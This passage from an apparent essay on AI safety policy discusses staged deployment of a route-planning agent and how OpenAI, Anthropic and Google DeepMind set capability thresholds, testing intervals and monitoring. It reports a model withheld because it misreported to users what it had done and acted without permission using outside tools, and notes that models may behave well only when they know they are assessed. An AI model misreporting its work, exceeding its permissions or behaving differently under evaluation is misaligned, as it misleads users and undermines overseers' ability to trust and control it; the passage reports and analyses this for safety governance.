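| Requests beyond travel | Tools and spending cap | Plans for requests that the developers didn't write | Permissions, though not messages it has sent |
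| Changes to its own code | Tests and safeguards, which it can't edit | Fires, floods and other cases that it hasn't seen | The code, if people kept the old version out of its reach |

The later entries in the last column are less reassuring than the first ones, because the sequence works best for changes whose failures people can notice and repair. The company should therefore spend most of its testing effort on signals and messages, even if the planner makes far more mistakes with bookings. At some point it should also refuse to connect the planner to anything more, just as early stopping limits how hard a system optimises a proxy.

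### What the large developers do

The leading AI companies have written their own rules, mostly about what a developer must do once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, even if no release is planned. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

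One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain.

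The companies have found it hard to fix intervals and safety margins in advance. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. The alarm formula uses the same kind of margin. Anthropic dropped the buffer a year later, saying it could not confidently predict how much room a model had left with the techniques it had. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because teams were rushing their tests to meet the shorter deadline. Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater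 risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar history. In 2024 the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 revisions refer only to regular testing, but keep an alert that should go off before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The alert depends on capabilities improving fairly smoothly, since a large enough jump between two tests could carry a model past both the alert and the danger level.

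A fixed interval has another weakness. In Anthropic's own example, training becomes three times as effective in six months at the normal rate and nine times as effective at double the rate, so the company would be taking larger steps when it ought to be taking smaller ones. This may already be happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model hadn't met it. At the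 end of the month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Most of these thresholds measure what a model can do, not what its owner has connected it to, and for the route planner this is the bigger gap. Linking a planner to a payment service doesn't make it better at biology, hacking or AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds would fit. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. A company could cross it by granting access, without changing the model. Anthropic expects it to apply mainly to AI systems inside large AI companies for now, and later perhaps to those in governments.

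OpenAI comes closest to the planner's sequence in how it widens access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages. The company keeps a model in a closed environment during research, then tests its alignment and watches it closely while staff use it, and then adds protections for public release. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

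OpenAI has withheld at least one product because of test results. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

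The case counts against Kruel's premise that each generation of software does what people mean better than the last, since this model was more capable but less obedient than its predecessor. It supports his other premise, that developers keep only the changes that work. But the model OpenAI caught was doing badly on tests for exactly these faults, so the case can't show how well the same tests would work on a model that recognised the tests. OpenAI also compared two whole models that differed in many ways, so the result alone doesn't show which change caused the faults.

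*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November the company began letting outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. Outside assessors have less reason to want a model to pass, but a model may still behave well because it knows somebody is assessing it.
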